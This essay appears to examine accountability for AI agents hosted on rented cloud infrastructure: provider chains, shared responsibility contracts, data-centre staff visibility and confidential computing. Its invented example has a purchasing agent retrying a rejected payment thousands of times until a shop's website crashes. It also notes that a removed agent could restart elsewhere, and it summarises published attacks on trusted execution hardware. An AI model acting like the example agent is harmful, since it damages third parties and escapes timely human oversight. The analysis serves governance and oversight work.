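# Who Answers for Autonomous AI Systems on Rented Computers

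## Which parties stand behind an AI agent on rented computers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or other companies' online services. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, makes the decisions. A second, simpler program carries them out by passing the model's requests to the tools and returning the results for the next decision. The people who want the task done often own none of the computers these programs run on.

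They rent instead. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief from the Atlantic Council, describes cloud computing as metered, on-demand access to computing resources. The customer specifies what it wants to run, called a workload, and the provider manages the machines. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that the share of the world's data-centre capacity on companies' own premises fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% at the end of 2025. By then, hyperscale operators, the very large cloud and internet companies, had 48%. The other 20% was colocation, in which customers own the machines and rent space, power and cooling from a landlord. Hyperscale operators also lease the buildings that hold a little over 40% of their capacity. Together with colocation, that puts about two fifths of all capacity, by rough arithmetic, in buildings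 that the machines' operators do not own.

A host is any party that supplies the building, the machine or the rented computing power that a workload runs on. There can be half a dozen companies between the lowest host and the person the agent is working for, and most of these companies don't know one another.

### A purchasing agent, invented for illustration

In an invented example, a joinery with twelve employees sets up an agent to buy its supplies. Every night the agent reads the stock list, compares prices on suppliers' websites and places orders up to a $500 limit. Its program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code can run without touching anything else on the machine. The joinery gets the sandbox from a platform that sells them to developers. The platform owns no hardware and rents virtual machines (simulated computers, several of which share one physical computer)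 from a cloud provider, which leases the hall for its computers from a landlord. For each decision, the program calls a language model over the internet. Another company owns the model, which runs on hardware in a different location.

E2B, a company that sells sandboxes, runs its standard service in its own Google Cloud account, according to its documentation page *BYOC (Bring Your Own Cloud)*.

### From the building to the task

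The landlord, or colocation provider, supplies floor space, electricity and cooling. The lease determines what else it supplies. Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*, a profile of one large landlord, describes leases ranging from a single cabinet, where the tenant relies on the landlord for everything around it, to a "cold shell", a bare building with a power connection that a cloud provider fits out itself. A landlord may also be a tenant. Equinix, another colocation company, warns investors that it could fail to renew leases on its data centres and that it depends on third parties for their internet connections.

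The next party is the owner of the machines. In the joinery's case this is the cloud provider, but a cloud provider can also be a reseller, leasing machines or buying capacity from a competitor and selling it on. Brackett gives several real examples. Oracle contracted Crusoe, a younger company that rents out computing power mainly for AI, to build capacity for OpenAI. Google agreed to use CoreWeave, a similar company, to deliver computing power to OpenAI. Nvidia, the chip maker, sells a cloud service that runs on other cloud providers' infrastructure. A reseller has one contract with its supplier and another with its customer, and those two parties don't have to communicate with each other. Brackett expects that such relationships could complicate how companies share information and respond to incidents, which seems to understate the problem.

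A platform operator rents from a host and sells a ready environment on top, such as the joinery's sandbox. The business is already large, if the companies' own figures are right. E2B claims to have started more than three billion sandboxes. A customer may not know which cloud its sandbox will run on. Modal's *Region selection* describes a service that runs customers' containers (programs packaged with everything they need) across several clouds. exe.dev's *Sub-processors* names Amazon, Google and Latitude.sh, which rents out whole physical machines, as the hosts under its customers' virtual machines. That list is there for data protection and discloses the hosts to customers, but it gives the hosts no information about the customers.

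Large E2B customers can run the sandboxes in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, in which case they contract directly with the cloud provider. E2B still sets up and monitors the machines, but it receives only anonymised measurements such as processor and memory use, so it knows less about what the system is for.

The model provider serves the model that the agent calls. It usually rents computers too. According to Brackett, Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's cloud and OpenAI runs its models on Microsoft's.

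The system owner is above all of these parties. It starts the agent, gives it its task and permissions, and ought to stop it when it goes wrong. In this example, the owner is the joinery. The end user is the person who works with the agent day to day, such as the foreman who adds hinges to the stock list. In a consumer product, the owner and the end user are more clearly separate, because one company sets up the agent and members of the public use it.

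| Party in the example | Has a contract with | Has no dealings with |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Cloud provider | Platform operator, joinery, model provider |
| Cloud provider | Landlord, platform operator | Joinery, model provider |
| Platform operator | Cloud provider, joinery | Landlord, model provider |
| Model provider | Joinery, its own hosts | The landlord, cloud provider and platform under the sandbox |
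| Joinery (system owner) | Platform operator, model provider | Cloud provider, landlord |
| Foreman (end user) | Joinery, as his employer | Every host |
| Shop whose website the agent visits | Joinery, once an order goes through | Every host under the agent, and the model provider |

Real chains are often shorter than this one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that the largest infrastructure companies often supply the services in the middle too, and a company that owns the building, the cloud and the model has fewer outside companies to deal with. In longer chains, each party tends to see no further than its own contracts. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) called this limit the "accountability horizon", a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also uses. The landlord in the example can see only as far as the cloud provider. The joinery can see the platform and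 the model provider, but not the companies beneath them unless it reads the small print.

### One agent, two hosts

The purchasing agent has two hosts, one for the program that acts and one for the model that decides, each with its own machines and its own building. Large models run on specialised AI chips, which the acting program doesn't need. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for developers who run agents on machines they choose, suggests starting with one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk per agent, and prices a minimal container at about five cents an hour. The default sandbox in E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* has two virtual processors and half a GiB of memory, and costs about eleven cents an hour. The formula for that price counts processors, memory and seconds, and has no term for AI chips.

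Memory needs grow with the length of a session, so these figures are minimums. Even so, the model typically costs at least ten times as much as the container, according to the same guide. In a worked example, Anthropic estimates one to two dollars for model calls and a few cents for computing. A search for large or expensive AI workloads might well find the model's host, but it would miss the sandbox, where the agent places its orders.

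Knowledge of the task divides along the same line. The acting program reaches the model over an encrypted connection. The model provider therefore receives the text on which the model bases its decisions, while the cloud provider under the sandbox carries traffic that it cannot read on the way. (The records of the session do lie on the sandbox's disk by default. Whether anyone at the platform may look at them, or would, is another matter.)

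Who can stop an agent partly depends on where its components run. In the joinery's arrangement, the loop that calls the model runs inside the sandbox, so whoever shuts down the sandbox ends that run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the model and its loop (the "brain") stay with the model provider and only the sandboxes and tools (the "hands") run in containers. If a container dies, the loop reports a failed tool call to the model, and the model can request a new container. A host that shuts down a container in this arrangement interrupts one action, but the agent may continue.

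The computers on which an agent carries out its actions can also be run by a different company from the one that runs its model. Anthropic lets customers use their own machines or a sandbox provider for this, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*. In the version that Cloudflare documents, Anthropic sends a signal to a control program in the customer's Cloudflare account, and that program gives each session its own sandbox and filters its outgoing traffic.

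A session under Anthropic's developer kit has no overall time limit unless the owner caps the number of steps, so a forgotten agent may not stop on its own. The code and container are identical whether the agent runs on a developer's machine, a serverless platform or a company's own cluster, so an agent that one host removes can probably start again at another with little extra work.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

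Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the stock list and tries to order four hundred boxes of hinges. The shop's website rejects the payment, and the agent retries several thousand times until the site goes down. Who is responsible?

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, responsibility that comes with a role, legal liability, and moral responsibility. For rented computers, it helps to narrow role responsibility to duties under a contract and to define moral responsibility in practical terms, as the duty to explain what happened and put it right.

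The broadest sense of responsibility is having caused something. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. By that test, the foreman's muddled stock list may be a cause of the outage, and so is the landlord's electricity. Causation alone therefore rules out hardly anyone in the chain.

Contractual duties are far narrower. Porter and colleagues point out that the parties to a contract owe them to each other and, with very limited exceptions, to no one else. The platform may owe the joinery a working sandbox, and the joinery may owe the platform decent behaviour on its machines (the cloud industry uses "shared responsibility models" to divide such duties), but neither made its promise to the shop. Separate contracts can also leave some duties uncovered. *What's my role?* (2024), a study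 of safety-critical systems, adopts an existing list of ways that assigning roles can fail: nobody has the duty, two parties have it, or nobody told the party that has it. The duty to watch the agent at night could fail in any of these ways.

Liability means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. In negligence, the main route in common-law countries, the shop would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A party can sometimes be liable without having contributed to the harm itself, as when an employer is vicariously liable for what an employee did. The agent itself cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a person. Which of the companies fits a legal category such as "deployer" is a separate question.

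Criminal liability can also fall on the person closest to the system. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although investigators had documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues discuss the case as an example of what they call a "liability sink".

The remaining duty is to explain what happened and put it right. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) quotes a declaration on AI responsibility that asks, under moral responsibility, who is answerable. The shop needs an answer urgently, because somebody has to say what the agent was trying to do, call it off and repair the damage. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns the cleanup to the agent, as a stand-in for its author or designer. Taken literally, this cannot work, because the agent has no money or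 phone number and, on Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties. The idea of a stand-in is still useful, because there has to be a person or a company behind the agent, and the obvious candidate is the system owner.

But the system owner controls only part of what went wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers controlled by different parties, and argues that recording a company as owner of the whole does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The joinery cannot look inside the model, and the model provider could not have foreseen the joinery's stock list. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that some risks arise only when a model is used with a particular set of tools in a particular setting, and warns that risk management suffers when the party responsible for a risk has no practical control over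 it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that no single party in such a chain has a complete picture of the system or controls it from end to end.

In the hinge case, the joinery's staff know what the agent is for, but they are all asleep that night. The model provider has the text of the agent's requests, mixed in with those of all its other customers. The platform operator can stop the sandbox within seconds, and the cloud provider can stop the machine it runs on, but nobody has told either of them what the agent is supposed to do. The landlord could cut the power, but that would also shut down a hall full of other people's machines. A court might later hold the joinery, one of the others, or none of them liable. Knowledge of the task, the power to stop the machine and legal liability may thus lie with three different parties. The question is whether contracts, technical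 design or legislation can bring them close enough together for someone to act in time.

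## How do contracts divide the responsibility among them?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each publish a guide to who does what on their clouds, and all three call the arrangement the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for what it puts there. The guides explain this arrangement to customers and their auditors, but the binding promises are in the service agreements.

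The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides responsibility at the virtualisation layer, the software that splits a physical computer into virtual machines. AWS is responsible for that layer and everything beneath it, down to the physical security of the building. A customer that rents a virtual machine is responsible for its operating system, the software the customer installs on it, and the settings of the firewall that AWS provides. AWS calls its part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. Some tasks fall to both parties. AWS patches its infrastructure while the customer patches its operating system, and each trains its own employees.

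The line moves with the type of service. Google Cloud distinguishes four types.

| Type of service | What the customer rents | Who does most of the security work |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) | Basic computing power, storage and networking | The customer |
| Platform as a service | A ready environment for the customer's own program | Divided, with more for the provider than under IaaS |
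| Software as a service | A finished application, such as office email | The provider |
| Function as a service | A place to run short pieces of code when some event occurs | The provider, much as with finished applications |

Whatever the type of service, the provider is responsible for the network and the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for its data and for deciding who can access it. Microsoft also makes the customer responsible for its accounts and the devices its people connect from.

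These guides are written for two parties, but more than two are involved in running the joinery's purchasing agent. The cloud provider's customer is the platform operator, which rents IaaS and therefore has to patch the virtual machines and set up the firewalls. The platform operator then divides responsibility again between itself and the joinery, which would be responsible for the agent's instructions, its passwords and the $500 limit. Each contract makes the customer responsible for how the machine is used, and the joinery, as the last customer in the chain, can't pass that responsibility on.

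The guides also cover less than their name suggests. They divide the work of keeping intruders out, protecting data and complying with regulations, and their model does not include the shop. Nobody broke into the purchasing agent on the night it tried to buy four hundred boxes of hinges. The agent kept retrying the payment until the shop's website failed, which could have happened even with every machine patched and every password safe.

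### The same line, redrawn for AI

Microsoft's version for AI has three layers. The AI platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The AI application connects the model to users, data and other software. AI usage is what people do with the result. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it, so the division varies with the type of service, as in the older model. The joinery's model provider is responsible for the first layer, and the joinery is responsible for most of the other two. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* places oversight of AI use in the third layer, along with an organisation's rules for its staff.

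Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished AI products, because these leave them with the least to do. It also has a separate responsibility model for autonomous agents. Its companion guidance on securing AI advises customers to require a person's approval before high-risk operations, such as sending data to outsiders or changing system settings. A small order for hinges would probably not count as high-risk.

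Google lists its own responsibilities and the customer's for the service on which customers build and run agents. Google Cloud secures the infrastructure and the platform, monitors the platform for security incidents and responds to them. The customer must use current versions of Google's software packages, control access, secure its own applications, monitor them for security incidents, and comply with the law. The customer should also report incidents to Google "as necessary", which seems to let the customer decide when to report. The list gives Google no corresponding duty to pass on complaints from outsiders.

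AWS applies its "of" and "in" division to AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS says keeps the agent's code away from other customers' workloads. This protects customers on the same hardware but does little for a shop that the agent is meant to reach over the internet.

For the customer's side, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them with an assistant that arranges meetings. In scope 1 the assistant only finds free times. In scope 2 it proposes a time and waits for approval before sending the invitation. In scope 3 a person starts it, and it books the meeting without asking again. In scope 4 it detects by itself that a meeting is due and books it. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a longer post on the same scheme, distinguishes agency (the actions a system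 is permitted to take) from autonomy (how far it acts without human intervention).

The purchasing agent is hard to classify. It acts within fixed limits, as in scope 3, but it starts itself every night, and AWS lists scheduling as one way self-directed agents begin work. That would put it in the top category, for which AWS recommends anomaly detection, automated containment and a person who can intervene. AWS also recommends "circuit breakers", which cut off an action that keeps repeating. One of these would have stopped the hinge orders early. AWS addresses its recommendations to the organisation that deploys the agent, but a joinery with twelve employees has no security team to carry them out and may not know they exist.

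Some evidence suggests that customers struggle to meet their share of the responsibility. Microsoft (2026) reports that its security staff repeatedly find agents that their owners have shared too widely, left open without a login, or given more privileges than the agents need. The report promotes Microsoft's own detection tools and gives no rates, so it shows that such mistakes occur but not how common they are. Google, citing an industry report, also attributes most cloud security breaches to misconfiguration.

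### An auditor's list for the host

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of safeguards for AI systems. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) define a cloud provider as the party that delivers the infrastructure under an AI system, and make it responsible for controlling risks in the services it provides. The companies' own guides set the same boundary.

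Within that boundary, an auditor looks for limits and behaviour-based blocks that protect the provider's programming interfaces from misuse. The auditor also checks whether staff can see the automatic responses to unusual activity, such as a sudden change in how much computing power one tenant uses. The audit also covers the vetting of third-party software offered through the provider and the warnings customers receive about security flaws.

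None of these would necessarily have caught the hinge agent, because the interface it overloaded belonged to the shop and repeatedly submitting a web form uses very little computing power. The guidelines call for independent assessments at least once a year. These can establish that a provider has a process for handling abuse, but they don't ensure that anyone is on duty at three in the morning.

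A few controls are poorly suited to a provider that only hosts computers. Under one, the auditor verifies that the provider tests AI outputs for "excessive agency", including outputs that trigger unsafe actions by downstream agents. A cloud provider that also serves models could run this test, but the provider hosting the joinery's sandbox could not, because the model's answers cross its network encrypted. Under the guidelines, auditors should use professional judgement, so a sensible auditor would presumably look to the model provider for this test.

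### What the service agreements add

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe the usual terms on which companies sell access to AI models and related cloud services. Smaller customers get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. The provider reserves the right to set and change the terms of use and to withdraw or cancel the service at will. It disclaims legal responsibility for what happens when the service is used, and does little or nothing to check who its customers are or what they intend. The research Cobbe and colleagues cite for the disclaimers dates from 2015 to 2021, before agents were a common product, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of any company's present wording.

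A host that can cancel at will can cut off a misbehaving agent without breaching its own contract, but it is not obliged to. The shop cannot insist on suspension, because it is not a party to the agreement. If the host acts on a mistaken complaint, it annoys a paying customer to help someone who is not one. The contract therefore gives the host very few reasons to act, although statute may provide others.

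The customer promises to follow the provider's usage rules. Microsoft, for instance, tells organisations not to use the agents it hosts in Microsoft 365, its office software, in scenarios that its AI service terms restrict. Those scenarios are unlikely to include buying hinges. A rule against disrupting other people's websites could well cover the thousands of retries, but only once they had begun.

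Platforms also have to pass conditions on to their customers. ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing in 2025 for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that a platform built on another company's model has to obey the model provider's terms and acceptable-use policy and make sure its own customers do not break them. To do this, the platform should rewrite the obligations in language its customers can understand, filter content, monitor usage and keep logs. This is one practitioner's account of good practice, and actual contracts may ask for less.

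Part of this route is missing in the joinery's arrangement. The joinery buys the model directly from the model provider, so the sandbox platform has no model terms to pass on and can hand down only its cloud provider's conditions. The joinery therefore receives two sets of rules from separate sources, and nothing in the arrangement requires anyone to check that they fit together or that the joinery has read either of them. In Pa's scheme, the platform also passes obligations on to its customers and explains the rules to them, but it has no duty to tell the model provider or the cloud provider who those customers are.

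Pa compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealer or rental company, and the customer to the driver, who is responsible for speeding and accidents. The comparison works well enough for someone who types a question and reads the answer, but less well for the purchasing agent, which acts while the customer is at home in bed.

A named contact for the running system would help, but neither Google's list of five customer duties for agents nor AWS's general model includes providing one among the customer's tasks. The cloud provider will have some contact details for its account holder, but the account holder is the platform.

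### Many hands, and how far each can see

This problem is older than cloud computing. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "many hands" problem to computers. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Teams write software together, using components written by other organisations. Nissenbaum also observed that software vendors claimed extensive rights over their products while denying responsibility for the damage those products did. She called the result a "vacuum" of accountability.

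Cobbe and colleagues argue that services have changed the problem of many hands, because the hands now belong to separate organisations that each keep control of their own part. A vendor in the 1990s typically put the components together and shipped a finished product, usually on a disk. Today each component may stay with the company that runs it, and the components work together only while data passes between them.

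The chain may even change from one run to the next, since the result of one step can decide which service comes next, and the full chain may be clear only after the outcome has occurred. Agents probably make it more variable, because the purchasing agent chooses which suppliers' websites to visit as it goes. Business arrangements also change. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud exclusively, but the deals Brackett described two years later involved several other suppliers.

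Each company therefore has a short accountability horizon. It may know whom its direct partners deal with, but little beyond that. This makes risks hard to assess in advance, because a proper assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how someone is using it, and often no party knows both. It also makes explanations hard to obtain afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences. A party that can't see the rest of the chain may not know to whom it owes an explanation, or what records to keep for one.

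Their case rests on legal and conceptual analysis, illustrated with examples. They did not trace real chains to measure how far along them each company could see. They were writing mainly about AI models as a service and questions such as who should answer for a biased result, so they suggest that supporting services are a less urgent concern if they could be swapped without changing the outcome. That is reasonable for bias, but it seems wrong for a runaway agent. The cloud provider under the sandbox is easy to replace and had no influence on the hinge order, yet it can switch off the machine.

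The case of the purchasing agent supports the argument only in part. The landlord is three contracts away from the joinery and the cloud provider two, so neither is likely to know that the joinery exists, and the horizon explains their silence. But the platform and the model provider each have a contract with the joinery itself. Either could look up the account and write to its holder, but they do nothing because the usual terms don't oblige them to look.

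### The duties that fall to nobody

On paper, the joinery is responsible for monitoring the agent after launch. Google makes the customer responsible for monitoring applications, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for oversight, and AWS expects the organisation that deploys an agent to monitor it continuously. But the joinery has no staff working at night to do this. Even a diligent owner might miss the problem, because Google's list refers to security incidents, and an agent that repeats a rejected payment may not look like one. The hosts monitor their own systems, which are working normally.

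No one is assigned to receive the shop's complaint. Suppose the shop's technician notices the flood of requests at three in the morning and traces them to an internet address belonging to the cloud provider. The provider can forward the complaint to the platform, which can forward it to the joinery, but the joinery's office doesn't open until seven. Existing duties to inform apply between parties to a contract. For example, customers report incidents to Google, and the Cloud Security Alliance's auditors check that providers warn customers of security flaws. Google concedes that even between provider and customer, responsibilities for managing incidents "aren't easily defined".

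To address the weaknesses of shared responsibility, Google offers customers secure starting configurations, closer support and access to cyber insurance from Munich Re and Allianz, an approach it calls "shared fate". This may well reduce the number of badly configured systems, but it does not give the shop anyone to contact.

Stopping the agent is different, because several parties can do it. If the joinery has followed AWS's advice, it should have a shut-off switch, but someone has to be awake to use it. Of the hosts, the platform is best placed to act, because it knows whose sandbox the agent is in and can stop that one alone, whereas the cloud provider might shut down other customers' sandboxes as well. The platform's contract with the joinery could include a limit on failed attempts, a phone number to call at night, and permission to pause the agent before investigating. A platform may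 have little reason to offer these terms unless asked, since it would bear the cost and most of the benefit would go to third parties like the shop.

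## What do the people who run the hardware know about what runs on it?

The platform operator can look up whose sandbox the purchasing agent is in, but the physical-layer staff, meaning the technicians and facility workers who install, repair, power and cool the machines, usually can't. They could switch off the agent's computer in minutes if somebody told them which one it was. However, their instructions describe the machine and include almost nothing about its use.

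No researcher seems to have published work on what technicians say they know about the workloads on the machines they maintain. *The Data Center as Technological Wilderness* (Taylor, 2019) draws on fieldwork in the industry, but it is about why pictures of data centres show no people. The remaining sources are operators' manuals, order forms, job descriptions and trade surveys, which show what information staff should receive. An experienced technician no doubt learns more from labels, gossip and the amount of equipment a customer brings in.

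### A repair ticket

Suppose a part fails in one of the machines that serve the joinery's model. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles such failures in its AI clusters. Monitoring software continuously checks each machine's telemetry (measurements the machine reports about itself, such as temperature and power draw) and takes a suspect machine offline. A testing suite then stress-tests it for many hours. If the machine fails, a diagnostic model works out which of its more than one hundred replaceable parts is probably faulty, and the system prescribes a repair. For a faulty processor, the technician first takes it out and puts it back in. If that doesn't help, the technician replaces the processor and, if the fault remains, the motherboard. The machine returns to testing after each attempt.

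The diagnostic model uses the machine's layout, sensor readings, error messages, test results and a record of earlier repairs. Many of these signals come from the stress tests, so they contain little information about what the customer was doing. In a live trial, the system could automatically diagnose 94% of cases on one type of machine and 83% on another, so for most repairs the technician doesn't have to work out what went wrong or whose job it interrupted.

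Technicians don't need to know what a machine was running to make routine repairs, because the software takes it out of service before anyone touches it. A loose card gets the same repair whether the machine was part of a training run worth millions or was answering the joinery's question about hinges. The failure itself may matter a great deal, though, because training a large model keeps thousands of machines in step, and one failure often halts the whole job. Wen and colleagues cite a failure every 15 to 18 minutes on average in clusters of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most large AI models run on.

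In colocation, the customer owns the machine and writes the ticket requesting work on it. Landlords sell this labour under names such as "remote hands". iCoreHosting's *Colocation Remote Hands Support*, a help page from a small host, has a checklist for customers that covers the hardware task, step-by-step instructions, the rack number and the machine's position in the rack, console access if needed, and whether the job is urgent or scheduled. The checklist in Fyra Labs' *Remote Hands* covers the customer's name, the machine's network name or position, and any test that would confirm success, such as whether the server responds to a signal after it restarts. Neither checklist includes what the machine is for, who depends on it, or what would happen if it were switched off.

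The customer is responsible for the consequences of the work it requests. Flexential's *Remote Hands* (2022) makes the customer responsible for communicating what it wants done. Liquid Web's *Colocation expectations* requires specific instructions for replacing parts and disclaims responsibility for any data or service lost as a result. This arrangement makes sense when the machine's owner makes the request, but it doesn't help when a stranger calls to complain about an agent. The caller has no authority over the machine, and the technician cannot judge what stopping it would do.

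Data center technicians can inspect customers' machines and control their power. Equinix's *Smart Hands*, the manual for its technician service, lists photographing equipment, recording serial numbers, and turning servers off and on again among the tasks available. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* adds that customers can ask for power to a whole circuit to be cut or restored. H5 Data Centers' *Data Center Solutions Remote Hands* describes a service in which staff read out whatever a machine's indicator lights or console display. A technician doing this might see something about the workload, but is more likely to see a login prompt.

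Colocation technicians often know who owns the machine. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025) describes them as working directly with customers, and its *Empowering Remote Data Center Management Through Self-Service* (2022) describes a system that texts the customer when work begins and then lets the customer and technician exchange messages. But in the joinery's chain, the owner is the cloud provider, so the ticket would not mention the platform or the joinery.

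The technician may not work for the host either. Data Center Dynamics' *Underpaid and overworked* describes a worker who went to Google's data centre in South Carolina every day for two years but was never a Google employee. Such outsourcing adds another contract to the chain, and a contractor who noticed something odd would probably report it to an agency supervisor first.

Facility managers have better instruments, but these mostly measure the building. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 data-centre owners and operators. Of those who answered a question about sustainability metrics, 87% collected power consumption but only 37% collected server utilisation, a measure of how busy the machines are. Among colocation providers, only 22% collected utilisation, because they would have to ask their clients for it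 and have a valid reason. A provider can therefore know how much power a customer draws without knowing whether the machines are working hard or sitting idle. Some organisations may collect utilisation data for other purposes, so these figures probably understate what operators could find out.

### What each party can see

The table below shows roughly what people at each layer would see of the purchasing agent. Companies divide the work differently, so the rows for the cloud provider's two teams describe a typical arrangement.

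| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Facility staff | Rack, serial number, fault, power and temperature; in colocation, the machine's owner | The platform, the joinery and the task |
| Cloud provider's operations staff | Which virtual machines run on which computers, and how much processing, memory and network capacity they use | What the programs inside are doing, and for whom |
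| Cloud provider's abuse team | Outsiders' complaints, the internet address involved, and the account behind it (the platform's) | The joinery's name and the agent's instructions |
| Platform operator | The joinery's account, and when each sandbox starts, stops and connects to the internet | The purpose of the agent, unless someone opens its files |
| Model provider | The joinery's account, the text sent to the model and the model's answers | The machine that carries out the actions, and the state of the shop's website unless the agent reports it |
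| System owner (the joinery) | The task, the spending limit, the passwords and the session records | The companies beneath the platform, and anything that happens while the staff are asleep |

Someone with access to all the records could trace a serial number to the virtual machine, then to the platform's account, and then to the joinery. Each lookup might take seconds. But the records belong to different teams and companies, and a technician at the rack isn't entitled to ask for most of them.

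### Why the host doesn't look

Providers have a limited view of what runs on their hardware partly because tenants, the customers who share a physical computer, are isolated from one another. The virtualisation software gives each virtual machine its own memory and stops one customer's programs from reading another's. To run the service, the provider needs to know how big each virtual machine is and where it runs, but not what is inside it. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) complain in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* that this leaves both sides "in the dark". Providers can't see how a customer's AI job communicates or what it will need next. Customers can't see the network layout or how busy the network is, partly because providers withhold such information for commercial reasons.

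They complain about waste. A provider that knew more about a job could place it better and recover faster from failures, so they propose an interface through which customers would tell the provider what a job requires, such as how often to save its progress. The provider would learn a fair amount about how a job runs but little about its purpose, and a customer running a sandbox that fills in web forms would have few requirements to report.

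On an ordinary machine, the provider's own software controls the memory, so isolation does not stop the provider from reading it. The restraint is mainly a promise by cloud companies not to read customers' data except in limited circumstances. Customers who store payrolls or patient records would hardly rent from them otherwise. Such a promise can apply even when the company is investigating the customer, as Microsoft's did in 2025.

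Inside the company, each employee gets only the permissions their work requires, a practice security teams call "least privilege". A technician needs a badge for the data hall and a list of repairs, and someone in billing needs the invoices. This limits the damage that a careless, bribed or hacked employee can do. It also means that a company may hold all the information needed to identify a customer even though nobody on the night shift can combine it.

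Scheduling software decides where each workload runs. It looks for a computer with spare capacity, and if that computer fails, it can start the workload on another. Some clouds can also move a virtual machine while it is running, and a sandbox may exist for only a few minutes. An entry in the scheduler's records that links a serial number to a customer is therefore true only for a limited time. Someone who reads the number off a machine at half past three needs to know what was running there at three. Canini and colleagues list job placement among the details that customers can't see.

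### Hardware that keeps the host out

Confidential computing replaces part of the provider's promise with a technical barrier. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network connection, but a processor has to decrypt them to work on them, which leaves them readable in memory. Confidential computing puts the data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the host's software never holds. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. With a GPU attached, the process works roughly as follows.

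1. The host starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor records a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and detects attempts to corrupt it or swap in an older copy.
3. The GPU boots in a confidential mode and produces a signed report on its own configuration.
4. The customer asks for attestation, a signed statement from the chips about the software they are running, and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
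5. If everything matches, the GPU releases the keys for the session, and the customer can send in secrets such as passwords or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
6. From then on the processor and the GPU encrypt whatever they send each other, so the host sees only scrambled data passing between them.

How much this covers depends on the generation of chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100s encrypt neither the GPU's own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. When a model is spread over several H100s, data passing between them therefore has to take a slower, protected route through the host machine. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds protection for both, although no cloud provider was offering it in this mode when the paper appeared. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026)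 describes a setup that protects prompts, generated text and weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on every link between them.

The host still sees a good deal. *EnclaveX* (2026) points out that trusted execution environments leave the interfaces for managing the machine to the host's software, because somebody has to allocate memory and processor time. The host knows when the virtual machine runs and how much power and processing it uses, and can use this information to make estimates about the workload. It can also normally stop the machine. Because it carries the network traffic, it could notice that the purchasing agent had contacted the same shop several thousand times.

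The host does not learn much about an agent from attestation either. The fingerprint identifies the software, and the joinery's agent may run the same software as thousands of others. If the task arrives after the machine has started, an agent that buys hinges and an agent that attacks websites could produce identical fingerprints.

Security researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. Some of the attacks need only control of the host's software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites Heckler, in which a malicious host sends a protected virtual machine false interrupts (signals that require its immediate attention) to make it misbehave. It also cites TDXdown, which runs Intel's protected machines one instruction at a time and counts the instructions to learn about the data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, cites RMPocalypse, another attack that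 breaks AMD's protections. Chip makers can fix some flaws of this kind with new firmware.

Attacks on the physical machine are harder to fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both place a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. In some designs, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an attacker who watches the connection can compare encrypted values and infer the original data. Researchers have done this with less than $1,000 of equipment. Many designs don't claim to prevent it. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of AI models, assumes an attacker who controls the entire host machine but does not consider attackers who tap the memory connection or swap the GPU.

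Confidential computing thus protects a customer better against the provider's administrators than against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. Technicians know the least about the workload, but they have physical access, which the design does not guard against. A physical attack usually also requires control of the host's software and undisturbed time with the machine, so a technician on an ordinary repair is unlikely to manage it alone. A host that wanted to read a customer's data, however, might find the staff to do it.
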